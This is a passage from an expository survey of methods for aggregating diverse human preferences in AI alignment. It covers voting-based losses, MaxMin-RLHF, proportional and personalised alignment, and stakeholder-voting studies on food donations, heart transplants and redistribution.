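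The constants κ and τ control how sharply each loss separates a win from a defeat, and λ keeps the scores finite. Both losses level off once the difference in scores is large, so increasing it further reduces them only slightly.

In the 55–45 example, both voting rules rank A over B over C. They follow the majority, but they rank A above the compromise, B, and leave 45% of people with their last choice. Neither rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition, so the order of two outputs can still depend on other outputs.

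The Kemeny loss also corrects large errors less strongly than the ordinary loss. If the score difference is 5 in the wrong direction and τ is 1, its correction is about 150 times weaker. The Kemeny loss may also fail to respect unanimity. Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule does not guarantee unanimity when features limit the possible rankings, although An and colleagues list it as doing so.

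The first loss is less closely linked to the Copeland rule than its name suggests. An and colleagues prove that the loss favours the majority's choice in any single pair, but the ordinary loss does too. The Copeland rule counts a 55% majority and a 90% majority equally, whereas this loss, averaged over labellers, gives the 90% majority eight times as much weight. When κ is very large and λ very small, summing the loss over all pairs gives the Kemeny rule instead.

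An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five to nine options. The ordinary loss often missed the Condorcet winner when labellers had different hidden contexts. The Kemeny loss always found it. The Copeland loss found it when majorities were clear but was unreliable near ties. They did not train a language model with either loss.

Another option is to keep the ordinary loss but reweight the comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found weights that ensure both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and studied robustness to clones.

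Any of these losses can still leave the same people dissatisfied on every prompt. Maximin training tries to prevent this. Pooled labels show that 45% of choices went against A, but not whether the people who made those choices are also outvoted on the next prompt.

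## Training for the worst-off group: MaxMin-RLHF and its rivals

Developers can tell whether the same people lose out on prompt after prompt only if they record who made each comparison. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses that record to sort labellers into groups and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains a single policy to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

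### What one reward model loses

When several groups judge the same outputs, the pooled share who prefer one output is a weighted average of the groups' shares:

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

Here *p*_u is the share of group *u* that prefers the output, and η(*u*) is the fraction of the comparisons that the group supplied. A single reward model learns *p*, so it mispredicts any group whose own share is different. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a minimum size for the error:

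$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the weights that fit the pooled data and the weights that fit group *u*. *D* is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their preferences are. If the groups supply 80% and 20% of the comparisons, the factor 1 − η(*u*) is 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the minority's minimum error is four times as large. A second theorem shows that the trained policy must also fall short of the best policy for group *u*, by an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

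The paper's impossibility result applies to MaxMin-RLHF as well as ordinary RLHF. It compares a single shared policy with policies made for each group alone. When groups want different things, any shared policy serves at least one group less well than that group's own policy would. The theorem is a good reason to measure each group's shortfall separately, but it does not determine how much one group should give up for another.

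### Sorting the labellers and training the policy

Developers rarely know in advance which labellers belong together. MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the groups and refitting a model to each. The developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model per group. For each labeller, they multiply the probabilities that each reward model gave to the labeller's choices, and assign the labeller to the model with the highest product. For example, if one model gave a labeller's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gave them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 0.34 and 0.07, so the labeller joins the first model's group. The developers then retrain each reward model on its own group's comparisons, and repeat the two steps until the groups stop changing.

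The policy's objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *r*_u is the reward model for group *u*. At each training step, the algorithm computes the policy's average score under every reward model, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's score. When another group becomes the lowest, training switches to that one.

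Suppose answer X is worth 1.0 to each member of a group that makes up 80% of users and nothing to the other 20%, while answer Y is worth 0.7 to everyone. Maximising average utility selects X, which averages 0.8 against 0.7 for Y. Maximin selects Y, because the lowest group gets 0.7 under Y and 0 under X. Among 100 users, switching from X to Y reduces the majority's total utility by 24 points and increases the minority's by 14, which many people would consider a fair exchange.

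If Y is worth only 0.25 to everyone, maximin still picks it, because 0.25 is more than 0. The majority loses 60 points and the minority gains 5. Maximin would make the same choice if the minority were one user in a million, because its objective does not include group sizes.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the 80% majority, who wanted positive reviews, and the 20% minority always preferred the shorter review. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this experiment did not test a case where the two groups' preferences cannot both be met.

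For the second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate labellers with different preferences. They first trained single reward models on mixtures of data from two groups and measured how often each model predicted a group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
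| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had occurred by a ratio of 2:1, when the reward model was already slightly worse than chance for that group. The researchers then compared policies on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against the base model's by each group's standard. The table lists the majority's win rate first, then the minority's.

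| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The minority's losses at 10:1 are believable mainly because they appear in all three pairs. The advantage of MaxMin-RLHF over a single reward model trained on balanced data is much less certain. In the second and third pairs, just balancing the two groups' comparisons recovered most of what the minority had lost.

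Expectation-maximisation sorted all the simulated labellers correctly by the fourth iteration. But the 60 training labellers were split evenly between two groups whose preferences were designed to differ. It would be much harder to find one dissenting labeller in eleven among real people who also disagree within their groups.

### Answers in proportion to their support

Maximin ignores the size of a group, whereas proportional alignment takes it into account. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy should give each answer with a probability roughly equal to the share of people who rank it first. It defines a group as everyone with the same favourite answer, and measures proportionality by α, the lowest ratio of an answer's probability to its group's share of the population. If a policy never gives one group's favourite answer, α is 0.

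Random dictatorship would achieve an α of 1, but it requires knowing people's first choices, which comparisons do not always reveal. Suppose half of one population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, while in a second population half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but B is the first choice of nobody in the first and of half the people in the second.

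Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks an answer first must choose it in every pairing, so the group can't be larger than the answer's share of votes in its worst pairing. Kim and colleagues call that share *u*_i and set the policy to

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the earlier 55–45 example, the limits for A, B and C are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The policy gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, which is exactly proportional. With the evenly split populations, all three limits are 0.5 and the policy gives each answer a third of the time, even when nobody ranks B first.

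In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF's choice beat a randomly picked film in 78% of comparisons but had an α of 0, while the proportional policy won 60% and had an α of 0.49. A setting that favours answers with higher limits moves the policy gradually between these results. The differences were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on general instructions. When labellers differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the proportional method had an α of 0.143 and a win rate of 76.1%, compared with 0.132 and 77.0% for DPO. An AI model had to classify which group each answer suited, which added noise to these measurements.

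The method's way of sharing out answers does not always share out benefits to people. In the 80–20 example, the policy gives Y one time in five, regardless of who asks. If Y is the answer that mentions the grant, a student who needs the grant and asks once will probably not hear about it, while a fifth of the students who don't need it will.

### A set of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep several reward models and train a separate policy for each. The reward models have weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the models that score the first output higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 80% of students choose the essay answer, models with a combined weight of 0.8 should score it higher.

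This method needs neither labellers' identities nor declared groups. The first model learns from the share of labellers who chose each output, each later model learns from the remaining error, and the weights are then refitted. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed to reach a given average squared error is at most proportional to 1 divided by that error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, so their training method only approximates one.

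They trained sets of eight models on each of four datasets and compared them with the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. On a pair that splits 80–20, such a model predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.04. Two to four models were enough to beat this benchmark on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six. The benchmark is a weak test of prediction, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict 80%. The set adds several different rankings, each of which can guide its own policy.

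Developers can then show users the answers from all the policies, merge those answers into one, let each user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random selection treats the college student much as proportional alignment does. Letting users choose is closer to personalisation.

The approach also requires several labels for each comparison. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10, whereas Anthropic's 2022 data and PRISM have one. Matching every split also does not identify which labellers dissent. If 20% of labellers dissent on each of two prompts, the set fits equally well whether one model dissents on both or a different model dissents on each, so a calibrated set can still fail to reveal a group that loses every time.

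### Group weights that change during training

Some groups may not want to hand over their data. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends only results to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) applies this to RLHF. At each step, the server sends the policy's outputs to every group, each group scores them with its own small model, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

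The server can take the average, the lowest or the highest score. Srewa and colleagues add an adaptive method that gives more weight to groups the policy has served badly so far:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}, \qquad R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

Here *h*_g is group *g*'s past alignment score, *r*_g is its score for the current output, and *N* is the number of groups. If two groups have past scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.98, so training optimizes almost entirely for the second group.

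The server uses the adaptive method only when a fairness index falls below 0.9, and otherwise takes the plain average. The index for a question is 1/(1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. If two groups score 0.8 and 0.4, the index is exactly 0.9, so one group can score twice as high as another without triggering the adaptive weights.

The researchers tested the methods on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, with countries as the groups and 2,554 questions from Pew's international opinion surveys. The policy had to predict how a group would answer. In many settings every method had a fairness index of 0.98 or 0.99, so the index barely distinguished them. The differences were larger in the ranking task, where the policy put the possible answers in order of popularity. With a reward for putting options in the right positions, adaptive weights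 had the highest average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive method's worst-country score, but its table lists that number as the average.

So the evidence that adaptive weights protect the worst-off group is weak. The task also measures how well a model predicts survey answers, not whether people in those countries would be happy with its behaviour.

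### Personal models in place of an aggregate

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) rejects the search for a better aggregation rule, arguing that training on combined preferences serves a hypothetical average user who resembles nobody in particular. A developer can instead store a numerical summary of each user's preferences, train a small set of additional weights for each user, or put the user's history and stated preferences into the prompt. A system can also ask users about their needs before it answers; for example, the college assistant could ask whether a student needs financial help.

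The table shows the results of the main approaches on the 80–20 example. Each cell gives the majority's utility, then the minority's. The results for the personal model assume that it correctly identifies which answer each user prefers.

| Approach | Y is worth 0.7 | Y is worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 / 0 |
| Maximin | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Proportional to group size | 0.94 / 0.14 | 0.85 / 0.05 |
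| Personal models | 1.00 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.25 |

Personal models do at least as well for both groups as any other approach, so Gârbacea claims that they help minorities without making the majority worse off. This is true when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, as with the grant, but not when it affects other people. Instructions for robbing a bank may suit the user but endanger the people in the bank, whose preferences the user's model doesn't take into account.

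Gârbacea also acknowledges risks to users, including filter bubbles, manipulation and models that hold people to their old values. As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which every user's model obeys the same safety limits. Those limits are sensible, but people disagree about where to set them, so someone still has to aggregate preferences. Personalisation reduces the aggregation problem to questions that need one answer for all users.

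### Who gains by exaggerating

Under maximin, a group can gain by overstating how much a compromise hurts it. When Y is worth 0.7 to everyone, maximin picks Y. If the majority made Y appear to be worth −0.5 to them, the lowest score would be −0.5 under Y and 0 under X, so maximin would pick X, which the majority prefers. A minority can use the same tactic against a compromise when there is another answer it likes better. Labellers who only make comparisons can't report scores, but someone who would honestly choose X over Y 60% of the time can make the preference look stronger by choosing X every time.

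In the film experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how much one group could raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under ordinary RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a version of their own method that leans slightly towards majority favourites. They also prove that under the purely proportional method, a group with share *w* cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2. For a 20% group the limit is 60%, but a tighter bound applies when few people outside the group like its favourite. In the 80–20 example, that bound is 20%, so the minority cannot gain by misreporting.

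Under a strategyproof rule, nobody gains by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a rule must work like a menu. Other people's reports determine which model behaviours are available to a person, and the rule picks that person's favourite among them. Exaggerating doesn't help because people cannot add anything to their own menu. A separate vote on each choice is strategyproof because it records which option a person prefers and ignores how strongly.

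Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof learner that Kleine Buening and colleagues designed for noisy comparisons. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the standard way of fitting a reward model to choices. As the name suggests, the learner takes the median of separately fitted models, whereas pooling would in effect average them.

A median resists exaggeration. For example, five labellers might judge answers on one feature, whether the answer mentions financial aid. Three slightly dislike it, with fitted weights of −0.1, and two need it, with weights of 1.0. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. If one of the two who need it exaggerates and reports 10, the mean rises to 2.14 but the median stays at −0.1.

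However, the median also disregards strong preferences that are genuine. Here it favours leaving out financial aid, which makes two honest labellers worse off by 1.0 each and the other three better off by 0.1 each. Fitting a separate model to each person also reduces accuracy, because each model learns only from that person's comparisons. The median PRISM participant supplied 19, too few to estimate many features reliably. A developer should therefore accept these drawbacks only where labellers have both a stake in the outcome and the means to influence it. Anonymous contractors paid per comparison usually have little reason to plan a campaign of false answers, but organised users of a public feedback button might.

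### Whose comparisons to buy next

The methods so far start from labels that developers already have. In their proposal *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) consider whose labels to collect. They assume that an AI model guesses every person's choices from a profile and that developers can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real answers. The guesses are less accurate for some people, so buying real answers at random leaves those people poorly represented.

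Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, gives each person *i* a utility *U*_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person in the training data. The value of buying the answer to comparison *j* from person *i* is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here *s*_ij is the estimated error in the AI's guess, *M* is the number of comparisons per person, and *w*_i is the priority the developer gives that person. The exponent ρ sets how much extra weight goes to people whom the data represent badly. When ρ is 1, they get no extra weight. When ρ is −5, an answer from someone with a utility of 0.75 counts almost twice as much as an equally informative answer from someone with a utility of 0.90. The algorithm buys the most valuable answer, updates that person's utility and repeats. The true error is unknown until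 the answer is bought, so three other AI models estimate it.

Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people from several world regions and collected 20% of the labels. The table shows the results for Africa, with utilities as percentages. The priority group was a randomly chosen tenth of the people.

| How the labels were chosen | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
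| None bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, double priority for the group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing labels well helped everyone, including the people with the lowest utility. Giving one group double priority helped that group but slightly reduced utility for the lowest tenth, even with the setting meant to protect them. With equal priorities, that setting raised the lowest tenth's utility by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across four regions.

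Policies trained on the chosen labels achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. In these experiments, finding the AI's mistakes mattered more than deciding whose mistakes to fix first. In the two regions where the researchers varied the fairness settings, each measure of utility changed by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. The method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points in the same tests.

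Ding and colleagues choose one batch from fixed predictions and do not retrain between purchases. In a programme with several rounds, developers could repeat the calculation after each one and spend the next round's budget on the people the latest model predicts worst. They would then be making a decision about fairness in every round, which they make by default when they recruit at random. They would need to keep each person's number of comparisons in the training data equal, as the original design does by filling the gaps with AI guesses. Buying more answers from someone then makes their labels more accurate without giving them more weight. If developers discarded the guesses and pooled only the purchased answers, the people they asked most often would also have the most influence.

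### Where the groups and the scores come from

Maximin's choice depends on how people are divided into groups. In the first section's example of seven students, maximin picked C, the full guide to the grant, because the student who was the first in the family to apply counted separately from the other two poorer students. If a developer records only "richer" and "poorer", the average utilities for A, B and C are 0.7, 6.7 and 7.0 for the poorer students and 10, 7 and 4 for the richer ones. Maximin then picks B because its lower group average, 6.7, is the highest of the three, although B is worth only 2 to the student who most needs help.

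Expectation-maximisation does not avoid this choice, because the developer sets the number of groups. With two, it will separate labellers along whatever difference best explains their choices. If that difference is a taste for short answers, the students who need the grant would be scattered across both groups. Declared groups can combine people with very different values. Srewa and colleagues group people by country, yet Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of the five countries they surveyed. Personal models and Ding's method avoid group boundaries, but they need a profile or history for every person. The proportional and calibrated methods need neither, but developers cannot use them to identify which people keep losing.

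Maximin also has to compare scores between groups, and the Bradley-Terry model gives no basis for doing so, since adding a constant to every score changes none of its predictions. In the example where Y is worth 0.7 to everyone, suppose 1 is added to both of the minority's scores. Their reward model fits their choices as well as before, but their scores are now 1.0 for X and 1.7 for Y. The lowest score in any group is then 1.0 for X and 0.7 for Y, so maximin switches to X, which is worth nothing to the minority. The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* is vulnerable to this problem because it compares the groups' average scores directly.

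Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy would remove the constant, but the size of the gain would still depend on how consistently the group's members choose. A group that always picks the slightly better of two answers gets widely separated scores, while a group with much more at stake gets a narrow range if its members are unsure or make mistakes. Developers could ask people directly how much each answer matters to them, but that would encourage the exaggeration that the median was meant to prevent.

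## Food donations, heart transplants and shared money: stakeholders as voters

Unlike maximin, a voting rule based on rankings doesn't need a common scale, and the people affected can decide openly how much each group's votes count. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, the charity's staff choose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there.

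A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the charity's donations. Nobody had planned this. Staff often chose recipients for convenience and tended to remember the ones they had used recently. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so it can leave out the people who need food most. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, and the researchers asked its stakeholders how the software should weigh need against distance.

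### One model per participant

The study had 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients of a donation. Eight factors described the options, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area the organisation served, and the number of weeks since its last donation. From participant *i*'s choices the researchers fitted a set of weights β*ᵢ*, which give a possible delivery with features *x* the score

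$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

The method resembles the Bradley-Terry model but assumes that the random variation in people's choices follows a normal distribution.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the model fitted to their comparisons and five preferred their own rule. One man kept his rule because he thought policy should follow from principles and not from individual cases, although it predicted only 76% of his choices on new comparisons, against 90% for the fitted model. The form of the question affected people's priorities. One staff member put most weight on practical matters such as travel time in her comparisons, but favoured poverty and income in her written rule.

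For each new donation, the software uses every participant's model to rank all eligible organisations, and combines the rankings by Borda count. A staff member sees the top twelve, with each stakeholder group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice. *WeBuildAI* reports that the top twelve often included no group's first choice, which fits the Borda count's tendency to favour compromises.

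### Who set the weights

The researchers asked participants how much influence each group should have, and averaged their answers. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Thirteen of 15 gave the most to the staff, who run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least influence or tied them for least, because their part ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers then split each group's votes equally among its members.

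| Group | Participants | Share of votes | Votes per person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Weights like these can decide who gets the food. Suppose staff and volunteers rank a nearby pantry first, a mid-sized shelter second and a distant pantry in a poor area third. Recipient organisations rank them in the opposite order, and donors put the distant pantry first, the nearby one second and the shelter last. With one vote per person, the distant pantry wins with 28 Borda points to the nearby pantry's 24. With the participants' weights, the nearby pantry wins by 141 to 70, and the distant pantry comes last.

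With separate models, a person's influence also doesn't depend on how many comparisons they answer. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models. These extra answers would have given them more influence if the labels had been pooled, but they got no extra votes.

But each participant's opinion about the weights counted equally, so the average depended on who was chosen to participate. The clients who eat the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and they generally knew little about how the deliveries worked, so Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them.

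### The effect on who would receive food

The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018. The table compares the algorithm's choices with the staff's actual choices. The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Staff's choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
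| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The participants' values explain little of the fall in inequality, since picking organisations at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that their votes mattered, because neither random selection nor the staff's choices favoured those areas. The algorithm favoured them without making drives longer. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but it could not show whether organisations would have wanted the extra deliveries or whether volunteers would have signed up for them.

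### Asking about outcomes

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that comparisons of individual decisions confuse means with ends. Earlier surveys on organ allocation asked people which of two patients should come first, or which patient characteristics should matter more. People's answers to the first question can change from one sitting to the next. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the overall results of two allocation policies.

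Each policy had six outcomes: the years of life gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for socially disadvantaged patients and for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel. In one comparison, one policy had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the other, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The policies were hypothetical, and some might have been impossible to achieve.

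The researchers scaled each outcome from 0 to 1, with higher values better, and assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum:

$$u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k x_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The software chooses each comparison to narrow down the weights. With only two outcomes, it could first offer a choice between a gain on one and an equal gain on the other. Someone who prefers the gain on the first outcome must give that outcome a weight above 0.5. The software might then ask whether a gain of 0.1 on the first outcome is worth a loss of 0.3 on the second, which is an even trade if the first outcome's weight is 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, so after five answers the range is about 0.03 wide.

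With six outcomes, the software keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and takes a central point among them. It then offers the person two policies that are equally good at that point but differ where the weights are most uncertain. If 30 such comparisons leave too much uncertainty, a second phase starts with millions of candidate sets of weights and discards those the answers have ruled out. The person then ranks a small random sample of policies by comparing them two at a time. That ranking rules out more candidates, and the process repeats until few remain. If the person answers consistently, the result is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of their true weights.

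Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. They needed 39.8 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten new comparisons, or 80.0% when excluding comparisons they called too close to decide. Thirteen participants also explained their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to language models, but none of the models predicted the answers better than the weighted sum.

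The researchers averaged everyone's weights. Life years gained had the highest average weight at 0.37, followed by waiting-list survival at 0.28, while distance had only 0.04. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people probably cared about them far more than the average suggests. Averaging the weights amounts to maximising average utility, assuming everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

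### What the 95% and 66% measure

To turn the average weights into a policy, the researchers used data on US heart transplants from January to March 2019 to work out which allocations would have been best with full knowledge of later events. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, then tested it in a simulation of April to December. The two percentages compare a policy's utility, under the average weights, with that of the best allocation possible with perfect foresight.

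| | Current US policy | Most life years per heart | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, socially disadvantaged patients | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
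| Share of the best utility | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

A policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years already reaches 92% (second column), so most of the improvement over the current policy comes from prioritizing life years. The other five weights add about three points, mainly by giving more transplants to disadvantaged patients.

The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave everyone's preferences unchanged, but the current policy would then score 84% and the new one 97%. The 95% measures how well the new policy serves the average preferences of 26 academics, not the share of people who would approve of it, and the academics' preferences may differ from those of patients and surgeons.

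### A rule that players tried before voting

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) had participants vote on a redistribution rule after experiencing its effects. Four people played an investment game over ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and the rule divided the proceeds.

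The researchers began with three rules. If the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and the other three players each contribute both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

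Each rule has a weakness. Equal division rewards people who contribute nothing, and the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, richer players contributed less when the others were poorer.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to design a rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, then tested it on new groups of people. They used data from those games to improve the simulated players and repeated the process. This procedure resembles the rounds of RLHF, with simulated voters in place of the reward model.

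In the final tests, each group played under two rules and then voted on which to use for another paid game. The AI-designed rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie. The votes didn't compare the finished rule with its own earlier versions, so they don't show how much the repetition helped.

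The winning rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian principle of rewarding people according to the share of their coins they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins, which discouraged free riding.

Koster and colleagues also designed a rule using simulated players who only maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out. In a vote, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The minority in this game could protect itself because the majority needed its money. Poorer students using the college assistant can't protect themselves this way, because richer students lose nothing if the poorer ones stop using it.

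### Why chat assistants are harder

The charity needed eight factors and the heart study six outcomes, while the redistribution rule depended only on what players had and gave. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that matters in a chat response. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that even when preferences are weighted sums, the number of comparisons per person must grow at least in proportion to the number of features. At that rate, 600 features would take about 4,000 comparisons from each person. If preferences can take any form in which more of each outcome is never worse, the number of comparisons needed to find the best option can grow exponentially.

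Knowing who the stakeholders were did not guarantee that they all had a say. The charity had a contact list for three of its groups but could not reach the clients, and the heart study surveyed academics. The investment game was the only case in which everyone affected by a rule could vote on it. A company with millions of users would find it harder to include everyone affected, particularly if its assistant also affects people who never use it.

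The greatest advantage may be that the same kind of decision recurs. The same eight factors describe every food donation, so a model built from 50 comparisons can rank recipients for years, provided the person's views don't change. The list of recipients also doesn't depend on the algorithm. A chat assistant, by contrast, faces a new question each time, and its training changes which answers people compare.

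Developers could still use the method for narrow questions that recur. The makers of the college assistant could ask students, parents and school counsellors when an answer should mention financial aid, fit a model to each person's responses, and publish how much each group's votes count. That would settle one policy openly and leave the rest of the assistant's behaviour to ordinary training.

### Whether people can know what they are voting for

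A vote does not by itself give the losers a reason to accept the result. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe two reasons someone might have to accept an AI system's decision that they think is wrong. One is evidence that the system is more likely than they are to be morally right, in which case they might trust it as a patient trusts a surgeon. The other is that the decision came from a fair political process, such as an election. They argue that crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither reason on controversial questions, and that public input alone does not make a system's decisions legitimate.

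Stakeholder voting looks more like an election than those methods do, but participants may not be able to foresee what their answers will produce. Someone who compares two food pantries also helps decide thousands of later deliveries, because the model built from their answers is combined with 22 others and a set of group weights. *WeBuildAI* treats this as a protection against manipulation, because the link between a person's model and later outcomes is too indirect to exploit. But an honest participant can't trace that link either, so it is doubtful that answering the comparisons counts as consent to the results.

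Zilberstein and colleagues' approach suggests the best reply. People don't need to understand how a policy works if they can judge its results, which they do when they compare outcomes. This answers much of the objection, but the participants compared hypothetical policies before anyone knew what their averaged weights would lead to. The researchers could also show them the new policy's expected results beside the current one's and hold a vote, as Koster and colleagues did with rules that people had already played under. Participants would then see, for example, that the average heart would travel 731 miles instead of 610.

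Even informed voters can choose only among the options they are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that aggregating individual preferences, as Lee and colleagues do, is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For example, a participant in the heart study who thought children should come first could not have expressed that through any of the six outcomes.

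## Consensus statements and Community Notes: rewarding agreement across divides

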